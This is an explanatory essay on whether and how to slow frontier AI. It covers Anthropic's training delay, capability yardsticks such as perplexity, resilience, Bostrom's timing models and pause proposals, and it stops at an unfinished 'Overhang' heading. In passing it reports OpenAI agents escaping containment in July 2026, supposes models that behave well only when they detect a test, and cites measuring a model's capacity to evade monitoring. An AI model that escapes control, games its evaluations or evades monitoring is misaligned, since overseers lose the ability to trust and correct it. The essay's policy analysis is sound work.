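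Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security work, and began moving more than 100 others. Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay and that it could last longer if progress on safety was too slow.

Amodei said governments could limit the pace by restricting the computing power that companies use for AI research, or by blocking models that lack matching safeguards. Johnson reports that he was more "enthusiastic" about the second option because it gives companies an incentive to build safer technology. He suggested that a new law could let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when to order a pause. By contrast, the 2015 statement on gene-edited babies named no one to make such a judgment.

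The voluntary steps are much smaller than the legal ones. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei suggests a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a new model can help improve the next. Anthropic's own wait before such use is less than a quarter of that. Its six-week training delay looks like a bigger sacrifice, since Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that 6-to-12-month lead.

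### Why competition weakens voluntary limits

A company that slows down loses customers and researchers to those that don't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which all the companies may prefer that everyone slow down rather than race, but each can gain by racing, whatever the others do. OpenAI paused its model training after the July incident, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the industry might have to slow down. The company was releasing new models again by September.

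Amodei hopes that companies will compete on safety as well as ability, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says that once a few have done so, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 percent on the day he announced the delay, so investors do not appear to have punished the company for it, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

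Critics doubt that this is enough. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was warning about commercial pressure while his own company was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's strategy leads other companies to race toward superintelligence as well as better safety practices, and he considers even the best current practices badly inadequate. Amodei concedes that a leading company speeds up the whole field. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement.

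The day before Amodei's November essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models, an example of the competitive pressure on Anthropic, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Anthropic calls its own steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, and Amodei has suggested that it will not stand by while competitors pass it.

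Voluntary limits can therefore provide weeks of extra time, which may be useful. They are unlikely to provide the year or two that Amodei wants unless his rivals slow down too, which is why he is asking for a law.

### How capable is too capable?

A law or agreement that limits capability needs a way to measure it. On November 30, the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human ability. Under this proposal, companies could exceed a limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate, and the limits would move as safety improved. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

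In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever put more weight on the difficulty of stopping. In *Governance of superintelligence*, they called an attempt to prevent superintelligence "unintuitively risky and difficult" and thought it would require something like worldwide surveillance. The new proposal still leads toward more capable AI if safety keeps up, but it allows that safety may not.

The yardstick that Altman and Brockman suggest is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to guess each next word, or piece of a word. If the model gives the correct next piece a probability pᵢ at each of N positions, its loss and perplexity are

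loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss

Lower perplexity means better predictions. A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight options. If it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, and that developers' other methods mainly harness it. He published OpenAI's perplexity measurements, although they gave competitors a clearer view of the company's progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes perplexity as one useful measure and quotes a METR employee who thought it a much better basis for pacing AI development than training compute, which does not reflect gains in efficiency.

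Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with his own company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls pretraining loss "an excellent research tool" but a flawed basis for a limit. Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results in tasks such as writing code and solving science problems. The comparison below, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) takes from Kaplan's article, shows how much that stage can add to a model's capability. A higher score on the capability index means a more capable model.

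| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text almost equally well, as measured by their loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 or o3, but scores 12 points below o3. A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Three of Anthropic's models also have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

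Kaplan also argues that developers could shift the measured loss by changing the training mix or the format of the test. Each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the trends but not the numbers. He worries most that a cap on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which could be the more dangerous way to make progress.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much a cap might slow progress, using open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, ability rose about 52 percent as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, and a year's improvement would take about 23 months. The range is wide, roughly 16 to 34 months, and Ivanov doubts that the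 result would apply directly to those companies. Companies facing a cap would put far more effort into the methods it didn't restrict.

The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. Pachocki proposed limits based on loss and other measurements, and Kaplan wants to combine measures of a model's overall ability, its capacity to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Several measures would be harder to game than one. They would also make it easier for a company to argue that the measure it had just failed was the wrong one, so someone outside the company would need to make the final decision.

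### Preparing for what gets through

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would put less effort into limiting AI models and more into resilience, which means preparing society in advance to reduce the damage when harm occurs. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades as people learned to use them. They expect AI to spread slowly for the same reason, and they think people can stay in control of it.

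Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers can make a model safe on its own, because danger often depends on how someone uses its output. An email that persuades a customer to click on a link may be honest marketing or the start of a fraud, and the model that writes it usually lacks the information to distinguish the two. A spam filter or a bank's fraud check has more context. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore rely more on defenses like these, and on better computer security, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Governments, companies and ordinary institutions can all do some of this without a treaty or a definition of superintelligence.

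They also argue that keeping powerful AI in a few hands can make society more fragile. Restrictions weaken as the knowledge and hardware needed to build it spread. Until then, everyone depends on a few companies, and one failure can affect all their users. Wider access also gives defenders better tools. For example, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, many of them found by its models.

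But defenders need time to put a remedy in place. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a serious flaw in Windows. Two months later a malicious program called WannaCry used that flaw to spread around the world and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. The fix worked, but many organizations had not installed it. AI that finds flaws faster will help a company with a skilled security team more than a hospital with old computers. The problem is worse in biology, where a new vaccine takes months to make and distribute.

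Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that such weaknesses are a reason to invest more in defense, and that limits on models would not have led the hospitals to update their computers either. For AI that acts on its own, they recommend methods engineers already use with other risky systems, such as monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving a program only the access it needs. On this view, the July incident was a failure of ordinary security that better engineering could correct.

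Their argument is most persuasive for fraud, disinformation and other harms that grow as people adopt AI. It is weaker for dangers that arise inside the AI companies, where adoption has been fast. The danger from the July agents did not depend on hospitals or banks adopting them, and METR's findings suggest that AI is already helping Anthropic build models much faster.

Resilience and limits on pace can also support each other. During Anthropic's 14-day wait, its staff can still use a new model for safety and security work, which gives defenders a short head start. Altman's stated reason for slowing down was to allow "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels". A few weeks may be enough for an AI company to secure its own systems, but in 2017 many of the hospitals had not installed a free update after more than eight weeks.

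## How can the risk of going ahead be weighed against the cost of waiting?

Even a short delay can do harm, because about 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a more advanced technology might cure. People will want to hurry if they consider only these deaths, or to wait indefinitely if they consider only the danger of going ahead. Weighing the deaths against the danger requires measuring both in a common unit.

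The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped make the dangers of AI widely known with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) measures outcomes in expected years of life and finds that people alive today would often gain by accepting a high risk of catastrophe. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise kill the patient. His perspective is *person-affecting*, which here means it counts only people who already exist. An *impersonal* perspective would also count everyone who might live later.

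### Now or never

Suppose people must either launch superintelligence today or give it up forever. Bostrom puts the average remaining life without it at 40 years, since people live to about 73 and half the world is younger than about 30. He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07 percent of such people die each year, and at that constant rate the average person would live another 1,400 years.

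If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97 percent

This result depends heavily on how many years of life superintelligence would add. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 33 percent. The result also depends on how many people get the treatment. If only one person in ten received it, the average life after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the break-even risk would fall to 77 percent.

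### Adding time

In practice, people can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one. Let p be the probability that a launch today would kill everyone, and suppose that safety research reduces p at a rate k per year.

With a constant death rate m, people live 1/m more years on average, so launching now gives an expected (1 − p)/m₁ years. If people instead wait for a short time Δ, they live through that time, a fraction m₀Δ of them die before the launch, and the risk falls by kpΔ. Their expected years become

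Δ + (1 − m₀Δ)(1 − p + kpΔ)/m₁

Subtracting the value of launching now, and ignoring the tiny terms in Δ², shows that waiting pays when

m₁ + kp > m₀(1 − p)

The left side is the benefit of waiting, which is mostly the fall in risk. The right side is the chance of dying during the wait when a launch would have succeeded. Rearranged, the condition is

p > (m₀ − m₁)/(k + m₀)

People should therefore wait until the risk falls to this cut-off and then launch. From a starting risk p₀, that takes

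t = (1/k) × ln[p₀(k + m₀)/(m₀ − m₁)] years

This is the simplest of Bostrom's timing models. He derives the same formula in his Appendix A, with r in place of k, by writing life expectancy as a function of the launch date and maximizing it.

For example, if m₀ = 1/40, m₁ = 1/1,400, k = 0.1 and the starting risk is 50 percent, the cut-off is 0.0243/0.125, or about 19 percent. The risk takes about 9.5 years to fall that far. Bostrom's table lists 9.4 years because he defines 10 percent progress as cutting the risk by exactly 10 percent over a full year, which is slightly faster than k = 0.1.

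In this example, an immediate launch would give each person a 50 percent chance of the long life. By the end of the wait, about 21 percent of the original population would have died, but the survivors would face a much safer launch. Waiting would therefore raise each person's overall chance to about 64 percent and life expectancy from 700 years to about 900.

However, the model probably overstates the harm of waiting. It assumes that 1 in 40 people, or 2.5 percent, die each year. At 170,000 deaths a day, the real figure is about 0.75 percent, because most people alive are young and will not die for decades. Putting 0.75 percent into the formula lowers the cut-off to about 6 percent and lengthens the wait to almost 21 years. Today's population would die at a higher rate as it aged, so a more realistic wait is somewhere between 9.5 and 21 years.

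### Why slow and fast progress both shorten the wait

The best wait depends on how quickly research reduces the risk, but not in a straight line. These are Bostrom's results for a starting risk of 50 percent:

| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 1 percent or less | None |
| 10 percent | 9.4 years |
| 50 percent | 3.9 years |
| 90 percent | 1.7 years |
| 99 percent | About 1 year |

If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent of its current level each year, waiting a year lowers it by only half a percentage point. In that year 2.5 percent of people die, half of whom would have survived a launch, so waiting loses more lives than it saves. If the risk instead falls by 90 percent a year, it drops from 50 percent to 5 percent in the first year, and further waiting soon has little risk left to remove. The longest wait the formula favors is about 9.6 years, when the risk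 falls by about 8 percent a year.

Very high starting risks can justify longer waits. For a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, the table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists a wait of 14.3 years, but a reader on the online forum LessWrong correctly pointed out that the paper's formula gives 31.4. If the risk is 99 percent and does not fall, people should never launch.

If we assume that everyone now alive will die soon anyway and that nothing else is at stake, it follows that slow research is a reason to launch even at a 50 percent risk, reckless as that sounds.

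### Discounting, caution and tests

Bostrom then adds features that make the model more realistic. For a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, they change the best wait as follows:

| Assumptions, each added to the last | Best wait |
|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 9.4 years |
| A year of life counts 3 percent less for each year it lies in the future | 11.3 years |
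| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | 6.7 years |
| People are averse to gambling with their lives | 8.4 years |

Discounting changes the wait only modestly, but it greatly changes the now-or-never choice. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years today and 40 years are worth about 18, so the break-even risk falls from 97 percent to about 44 percent. The 97 percent figure therefore depends heavily on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Doubling the quality of life after the launch raises the break-even risk back to about 72 percent.

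Discounting usually favors waiting because it reduces the value placed on the future benefits of launching. But if life after the launch would be much better, an impatient person wants that life sooner, so discounting favors an earlier launch.

To model caution, Bostrom assumes that each extra year adds less value than the one before. If x is a person's total of discounted, quality-adjusted years, its value is

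u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1 − γ)

He sets γ at 0.26, based on studies of how people value health and longer life. At that setting, a person would refuse a coin toss between instant death and twice as much remaining life, but would accept it for slightly more than two and a half times as much. Many people would presumably still refuse. The studies concerned ordinary lifespans, so they are weak evidence about how anyone would value centuries of life.

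Safety research may not progress steadily either. Bostrom expects it to speed up once scientists can study the actual system. In one scenario, superintelligence is available now and would have a 50 percent chance of killing everyone if launched immediately. That risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months, 25 percent a year for another year, and slowly after that. The best pause is then 1.3 years, which leaves a risk of about 26 percent at launch.

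With safety tests, developers can follow a rule that bases the launch decision on the results, instead of fixing a date in advance. In Bostrom's version, the true risk could be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent, all equally likely at first. Researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the probability that the system fails a test equals its risk at the time. Leaving aside safety progress, one pass would lower the average estimate of the risk from 50 percent to about 20 percent, and one failure would raise it to about 80 percent.

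In a scenario where superintelligence is five years away, testing lengthened the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cut the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. Systems that began at 1 percent risk launched after about five months, while those that began at 99 percent launched after more than five years. In another scenario, testing shortened the average pause by two years, although the risk at launch rose slightly. These gains depend on dangerous systems not hiding their danger during tests. If a model behaved well only when it detected a test, passing would reveal much less about its risk.

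### Young and old

The best launch date differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that Bostrom hopes to give everyone, so she loses almost nothing by waiting for now. A 90-year-old has roughly a 15 percent chance of dying each year. With k at 0.1, his cut-off is about 60 percent, so he would gain from an immediate launch at a 50 percent risk. People in pain or poverty also have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch.

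Many ethical theories give extra weight to the interests of people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that this would favor an earlier launch, because the old, sick and poor have the least time to wait. He rejects the contrary view that a life is complete at about 70 and that further years add little. On that view, society should wait longer because the young have the most to lose from a failed launch. Bostrom argues that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which a successful launch might cure.

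### Counting future generations

The calculation changes if people who do not yet exist also count. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that delaying advanced technology causes an enormous loss, since humanity could otherwise settle other parts of the universe and support vast numbers of happy lives. But he concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a negligible share of the opportunity, whereas extinction loses all of it. By his estimate, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

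From this perspective, the relevant background risk, meaning the yearly danger that continues while people wait, is no longer the ordinary death rate. It is the chance, b, that something other than AI destroys civilization. If a successful launch would end that danger, the same reasoning as before gives a cut-off of b/(k + b). The table shows the result for a starting risk of 50 percent and k at 0.1:

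| Who counts | Yearly background risk | Cut-off | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 2.5 percent (death) | 19 percent | 9.5 years |
| All generations | 1 percent (end of civilization) | 9 percent | 17 years |
| All generations | 0.1 percent | 1 percent | 39 years |
| All generations | 0.01 percent | 0.1 percent | 62 years |

The philosopher Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) imply a background risk of slightly under 0.1 percent a year from causes other than AI. Such figures are educated guesses. The long waits also depend on the assumptions that safety research keeps reducing the risk by a tenth every year for decades and that the halt itself does no harm. A pause could go wrong in ways that slow safety progress or add to the background risk, such as by pushing work into secret military programs.

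Counting future generations supports a long moratorium rather than a permanent prohibition, unless people could have an equally good future without superintelligence. If superintelligence would let humanity survive and flourish for far longer, giving it up forever would waste most of the future.

Philosophers disagree about whether the interests of possible people should count in this way. In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer defends a person-affecting view, on which whether an act is permissible depends entirely on how it affects particular people. A stranger who is left to drown has a complaint, but when someone declines to create a happy person, nobody exists to complain. On this view, human extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but the absence of later generations wrongs no one.

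The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a well-known problem for such views. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, he imagines a woman named Clare. If she conceives now, her child will have a disease and live only to 40. If she waits two months, she will have a different child, who will live to 80. Most people think she should wait, even though conceiving now would not be worse for the first child, who would otherwise never exist and whose life would probably be well worth living.

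Policy on superintelligence has the same feature on a larger scale. A halt lasting decades would change whom people meet and when they have children, so most people born afterward would not have existed without it. A theory that counts only harm to particular people cannot easily explain why this generation should leave its successors a good world rather than a poor one. This difficulty is a strong reason to give future people some weight, but not necessarily the overwhelming weight that Bostrom's 2003 argument gives them.

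Giving even a small weight to later generations may change how long people should wait. The reader who corrected the table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also considered a risk that starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. In that case, people who think only of themselves would wait eight months and expect to live 1,120 years. If they gave up a tenth of those years for the sake of later generations, they could wait 11 years and still expect to live more than 1,000.

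### The critics of the 2026 paper

The paper dismayed Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who counts Bostrom among the strongest influences on his views of AI. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and measures people's well-being instead of asking what they want. He suspects that most people would refuse a thousand-year life if it came with even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he considers Bostrom's silence on consent "shockingly elitist".

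Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made a similar objection on LessWrong. He argued that existing people want their children to have happy lives, the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. He also objected that the surgery analogy leaves out a patient's ability to refuse. Bostrom replied that analyzing an operation can inform a patient's choice without taking it away. He added that concern for children favors waiting but concern for aging parents favors hurrying, so the two may roughly cancel out.

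That reply works for children already alive, but not for the wish that humanity should continue. Bostrom acknowledged that this wish needed a separate analysis, which he had set aside. It is uncertain how strong the wish is. One defender of the paper cited research by Stefan Schubert and colleagues (2019), who found that most people, asked without further context, did not consider extinction uniquely bad. But many more participants did when asked to imagine a very good future that extinction would prevent.

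Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that the ethical assumption determines the conclusion. If only living people matter and only AI can save them from death, he said, they should gamble on it. By the same reasoning, he argued, earlier generations would have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom said he would not endorse this person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thought it could be part of a more plausible position. He also thought governments are closer to this view than to one that counts all possible people equally, since they spend far more on current citizens than on the distant future.

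Häggström calls this kind of defense a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The charge has some merit, because although Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply" support for any policy, he also states without qualification that surgery is the appropriate analogy. When Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper in this misleading way, Bostrom agreed that they might.

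The LessWrong reader who corrected Bostrom's table also compared two cases. In one, a launch has a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. In the other, it is certain to kill 97 percent of people and gives the rest 1,400 years of life. The simple model treats the two as equal, yet almost everyone would find the second monstrous, and the first is arguably worse because it might leave no survivors to rebuild. Bostrom answered that the 97 percent figure shows only the point at which a launch stops raising life expectancy, and that he did not mean the simple model to show that such a risk is acceptable. He built his later models because the simple one leaves so much out. He also saw a moral difference between deliberately killing people and allowing technological progress to continue.

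Critics also complained that the paper offers a false choice between superintelligence and death at the usual age, since ordinary medical research, perhaps helped by weaker AI, might also extend life. Bostrom agrees that such progress would justify waiting longer. He models a sharp fall in death rates but does not estimate how likely it is. Halving the death rate in the worked example would lengthen the wait from 9.5 to about 15.6 years. Others pointed out that the worst outcome in the model is death, although a misused superintelligence might leave people in permanent servitude.

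The critics' case is strongest where it concerns what Bostrom left out. His arithmetic survives, and it answers those who treat waiting as free.

### What economists add

Economists have built models in which the prize is wealth instead of longer life. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones of Stanford supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. Society can stop using it at any time and keep the wealth it has gained. Each extra year of AI is worth having while

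v < g/δ

where g is growth, δ is the extinction risk, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones starts v at 6, and g/δ is 10, so society should begin. As people grow richer, another increase in spending means less to them and staying alive means more, so v rises until they should stop.

How soon society should stop running AI depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, a standard assumption, society should run AI for 40 years and accept about a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra wealth loses its value somewhat faster, society should stop after about four and a half years, with a risk of around 4 percent. At a yearly extinction risk of 2 percent, g/δ is only 5, and society should never begin.

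Jones also finds that people should accept far more risk if AI lowers death rates as well. This helps explain why Bostrom's numbers are so high. Once people are comfortable, more wealth is a poor reason to risk their survival, but a longer life is the same kind of benefit as the one at risk.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a new technology that makes every industry that adopts it more productive but may turn out to be dangerous. If it does, some industries may be unable to go back to their old methods. People gradually learn how likely a disaster is. The best policy in this model is to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up as confidence grows that it is safe.

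They also conclude that if a technology's potential damage grows in proportion to its gains, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because a disaster would do more harm and there is more to gain from learning first. Private companies adopt too quickly because they do not bear all of the damage. This argument supports managed continuation, whereas Jones considers when to stop. It applies better to AI tools that spread through the economy than to a single system that could kill everyone from inside a laboratory.

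### The value of keeping the choice open

Acemoglu and Lensman's result is an example of *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose a technology has a 70 percent chance of being safe and worth 100 units, and a 30 percent chance of doing 200 units of damage. Going ahead now has an expected value of 70 − 60 = 10. Suppose also that waiting a year would reduce the benefit to 90 but reveal whether the technology is safe. Waiting, and then going ahead only if the technology proved safe, would have an expected value of 0.7 × 90 = 63.

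Waiting can therefore be right even when going ahead looks worthwhile. It would still be worth 33 if the research caught only half of the dangerous cases, provided it raised no false alarms. But if people learned nothing during the year, they would face the same gamble with a smaller prize, and waiting would be worth only 3. The option has value only if information arrives during the wait and decision-makers are willing to act on it.

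Some information comes only from going ahead. New Yorkers learned how to make wiring safe by using it, and scientists may be unable to understand some risks of mirror life without creating it. In such cases, a halt has little option value unless researchers can learn enough from smaller or safer versions of the technology.

Waiting can also close off choices. People who die during a moratorium cannot benefit if the technology is later allowed, and Germany could not reopen reactors that it had dismantled. After a permanent prohibition, a country can resume only if a later government can repeal the ban and still has the people and equipment it needs. Under managed continuation, turning back remains possible only while each step can be undone.

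### The precautionary principle

People who distrust numerical estimates of catastrophe often appeal to the *precautionary principle*. Governments adopted a weak version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This version only rejects a bad argument for inaction. Stronger versions require developers to prove a technology safe before going ahead, as the Statement on Superintelligence in effect does.

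The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle give no guidance because there are risks on every side. A rule against any action that might cause serious harm would forbid both building a nuclear plant and closing one, since smoke from the coal burned instead also kills. Bostrom's paper makes the same point about AI, arguing that launching superintelligence could kill everyone alive, but that without it they will almost certainly die anyway.

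In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower version that avoids some of this difficulty. Under his proposal, people should choose the option with the least bad worst case only if they lack reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face an unacceptable outcome under the alternatives. The first condition is fairly easy to accept for AI. A 30-year-old who is content with an ordinary lifespan could accept the other two, but a dying patient could not, because the cautious option guarantees that patient nothing.

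The precautionary principle gives a clearer answer if the outcome to avoid is the end of humanity. Ordinary deaths during a halt would not bring that about, so a halt is the more cautious choice unless it leaves humanity exposed to other dangers for a very long time. The principle cannot settle whose survival matters most, so people have to decide that before it can give them a usable answer.

### Which inputs decide among the three responses

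Under the timing model, each response is best in different circumstances:

| Response | Circumstances that favor it |
|---|---|
| Permanent prohibition | The risk is above the break-even level and research will not lower it, or weaker technology provides nearly all the benefits |
| Moratorium | The risk is above the cut-off and falls reasonably fast during the halt |
| Managed continuation | The risk is already below the cut-off, or safety improves mainly as the technology develops |

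Much depends on the rate of safety progress, k, which may depend on which response is chosen. Amodei's change of mind about slowing down amounts to a higher estimate of k now than in 2023. If he is right, the case for slowing down is stronger than it was, even if the starting risk is the same. But nobody has measured k, and researchers who disagree about the size of the risk cannot easily tell how fast it is falling.

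The size of the benefit matters most when considering a permanent ban. If Aguirre is right that weaker systems could provide most of the benefits of superintelligence, even a modest risk from superintelligence is too high. That risk could be acceptable if only superintelligence could cure aging.

But people who agree on all these inputs can still disagree about what to do. Suppose they put the starting risk at 10 percent and k at 0.1. In the basic model, someone who counts only people alive today would launch immediately, since 10 percent is below the 19 percent cut-off. Someone who counts all future generations, and puts the background risk at 0.1 percent a year, would wait about 23 years.

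## When should a pause on AI come, and can it backfire?

The best-known call to pause AI came in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. In its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which has more than 31,000 signatures, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. The request did not cover other AI research or products already on the market, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

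The signatories hoped that laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Six months was very little time for that. After the Asilomar conference, NIH took 16 months to finish its first full guidelines on recombinant DNA, a much narrower subject.

Leading researchers disagreed about the letter. Bengio signed it, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, opposed a pause. American Affairs reported that he joked that developers would have to get through "Dog-like AI" before reaching the "God-like" kind.

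No laboratory paused. In April Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, so a six-month halt might have made little difference to the company. Google said in May that it was training its Gemini model. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company, xAI, in July.

### What people meant by a pause

In September 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes evidence-based ways of doing good, hosted an online debate about pausing AI. Everyone involved thought AI was dangerous, yet they could not agree on what a pause was, whether one was possible or whether it would help. In Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, the blogger Scott Alexander sorted their views into five positions:

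| Position | What would stop | What would end the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pause | Frontier training, at once | A date, perhaps six months later |
| Surgical pause | Frontier training, just before AI becomes dangerous | Rivals being about to catch up |
| Regulatory pause | Frontier training, while governments prepare | A working agency that can approve models |
| Total stop | All frontier development, for decades if possible | No set date |
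| No pause | Nothing | Not applicable |

Nobody defended the simple pause, although many participants had signed the letter asking for one. Alexander called the letter a watered-down compromise that people signed to show support for something else. Critics also thought companies needed more than six months to prepare their next big model anyway. The Sanders-Casar bill calls for a regulatory pause.

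David Manheim, who argued for a regulatory pause, was surprised that many opponents objected to something supporters were not proposing. He concluded that the two sides differed mostly in their predictions and much less in their values. People who expected alignment to go well opposed a pause, while most of those who expected it to go badly were open to evidence that particular systems were safe. If he is right, better evidence could settle much of the dispute.

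### Too early or too late

That evidence may come too late to be useful. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. People can most easily change how a technology develops while it is new, which is when they know least about the harm it will do. By the time they know, whole industries and ways of life depend on it. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time smog and traffic jams were obvious, people had built cities around the car.

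AI has gone through the same change quickly. A halt in 2023 would have disrupted few businesses, but according to Amodei, researchers could not have used the time well. They could use it better now, but a halt would affect millions of users and companies with far more money at stake.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes stopping as soon as governments can agree to it. Its draft treaty would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the Sanders-Casar threshold, and would require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban would start below the level that companies had reached by 2025, since developers had already used four or five times the 10^24 limit to train DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download. People could still use existing models.

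Bostrom recommends nearly the opposite, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers would move quickly until they had a system capable enough to launch, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. His timing model assumes a burst of safety progress at that point, a "safety windfall", partly because researchers could use the system to speed up their work. In some versions of the model, the windfall is valuable enough to justify reaching it sooner. In one case where the system would otherwise be five years away, the best launch date is after 1.3 years.

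A pause that begins when AI reaches a set level of ability would come between these two. Companies' if-then commitments work this way, and so does the surgical pause. Such a pause wouldn't stop work on harmless models, and a leading company could do it alone by using up its lead. But the size of the lead limits the length of the pause. Alexander imagines the West two years ahead of China, which would allow a pause of almost two years. Bostrom thinks the current leader, whoever it is, is only a few months ahead of its competitors.

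Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can predict AI's abilities well enough to stop at the last moment, because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model and progress is volatile, especially if AI starts to automate AI research. They add that waiting makes a halt harder to verify, because chips may spread and more suppliers may learn to make them.

Because of this uncertainty, developers who want to avoid stopping too late will probably have to give up some harmless progress. Suppose AI will become dangerous at some point within the next ten doublings of training compute, and every point is equally likely. Developers who stop after five doublings have a 50 percent chance of being too late. To reduce that chance to 10 percent, they must stop after one. If they are in time, they will on average have given up four and a half doublings that would have been harmless. That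 sacrifice is far easier to justify if the danger is extinction than if it is a recession.

Bostrom's advice also depends on developers being able to contain a finished system while they study it. In his basic models, the AI can cause a catastrophe only at launch. But OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026 while they were still inside the company. If a superintelligence could escape during testing, the most productive months for safety research would also be the most dangerous. Bostrom is probably right that researchers learn more from more advanced systems. The best time to pause would then be the last point when developers can still contain their systems. Since nobody knows where that point is, developers should pause earlier than his models suggest.

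### Overhang

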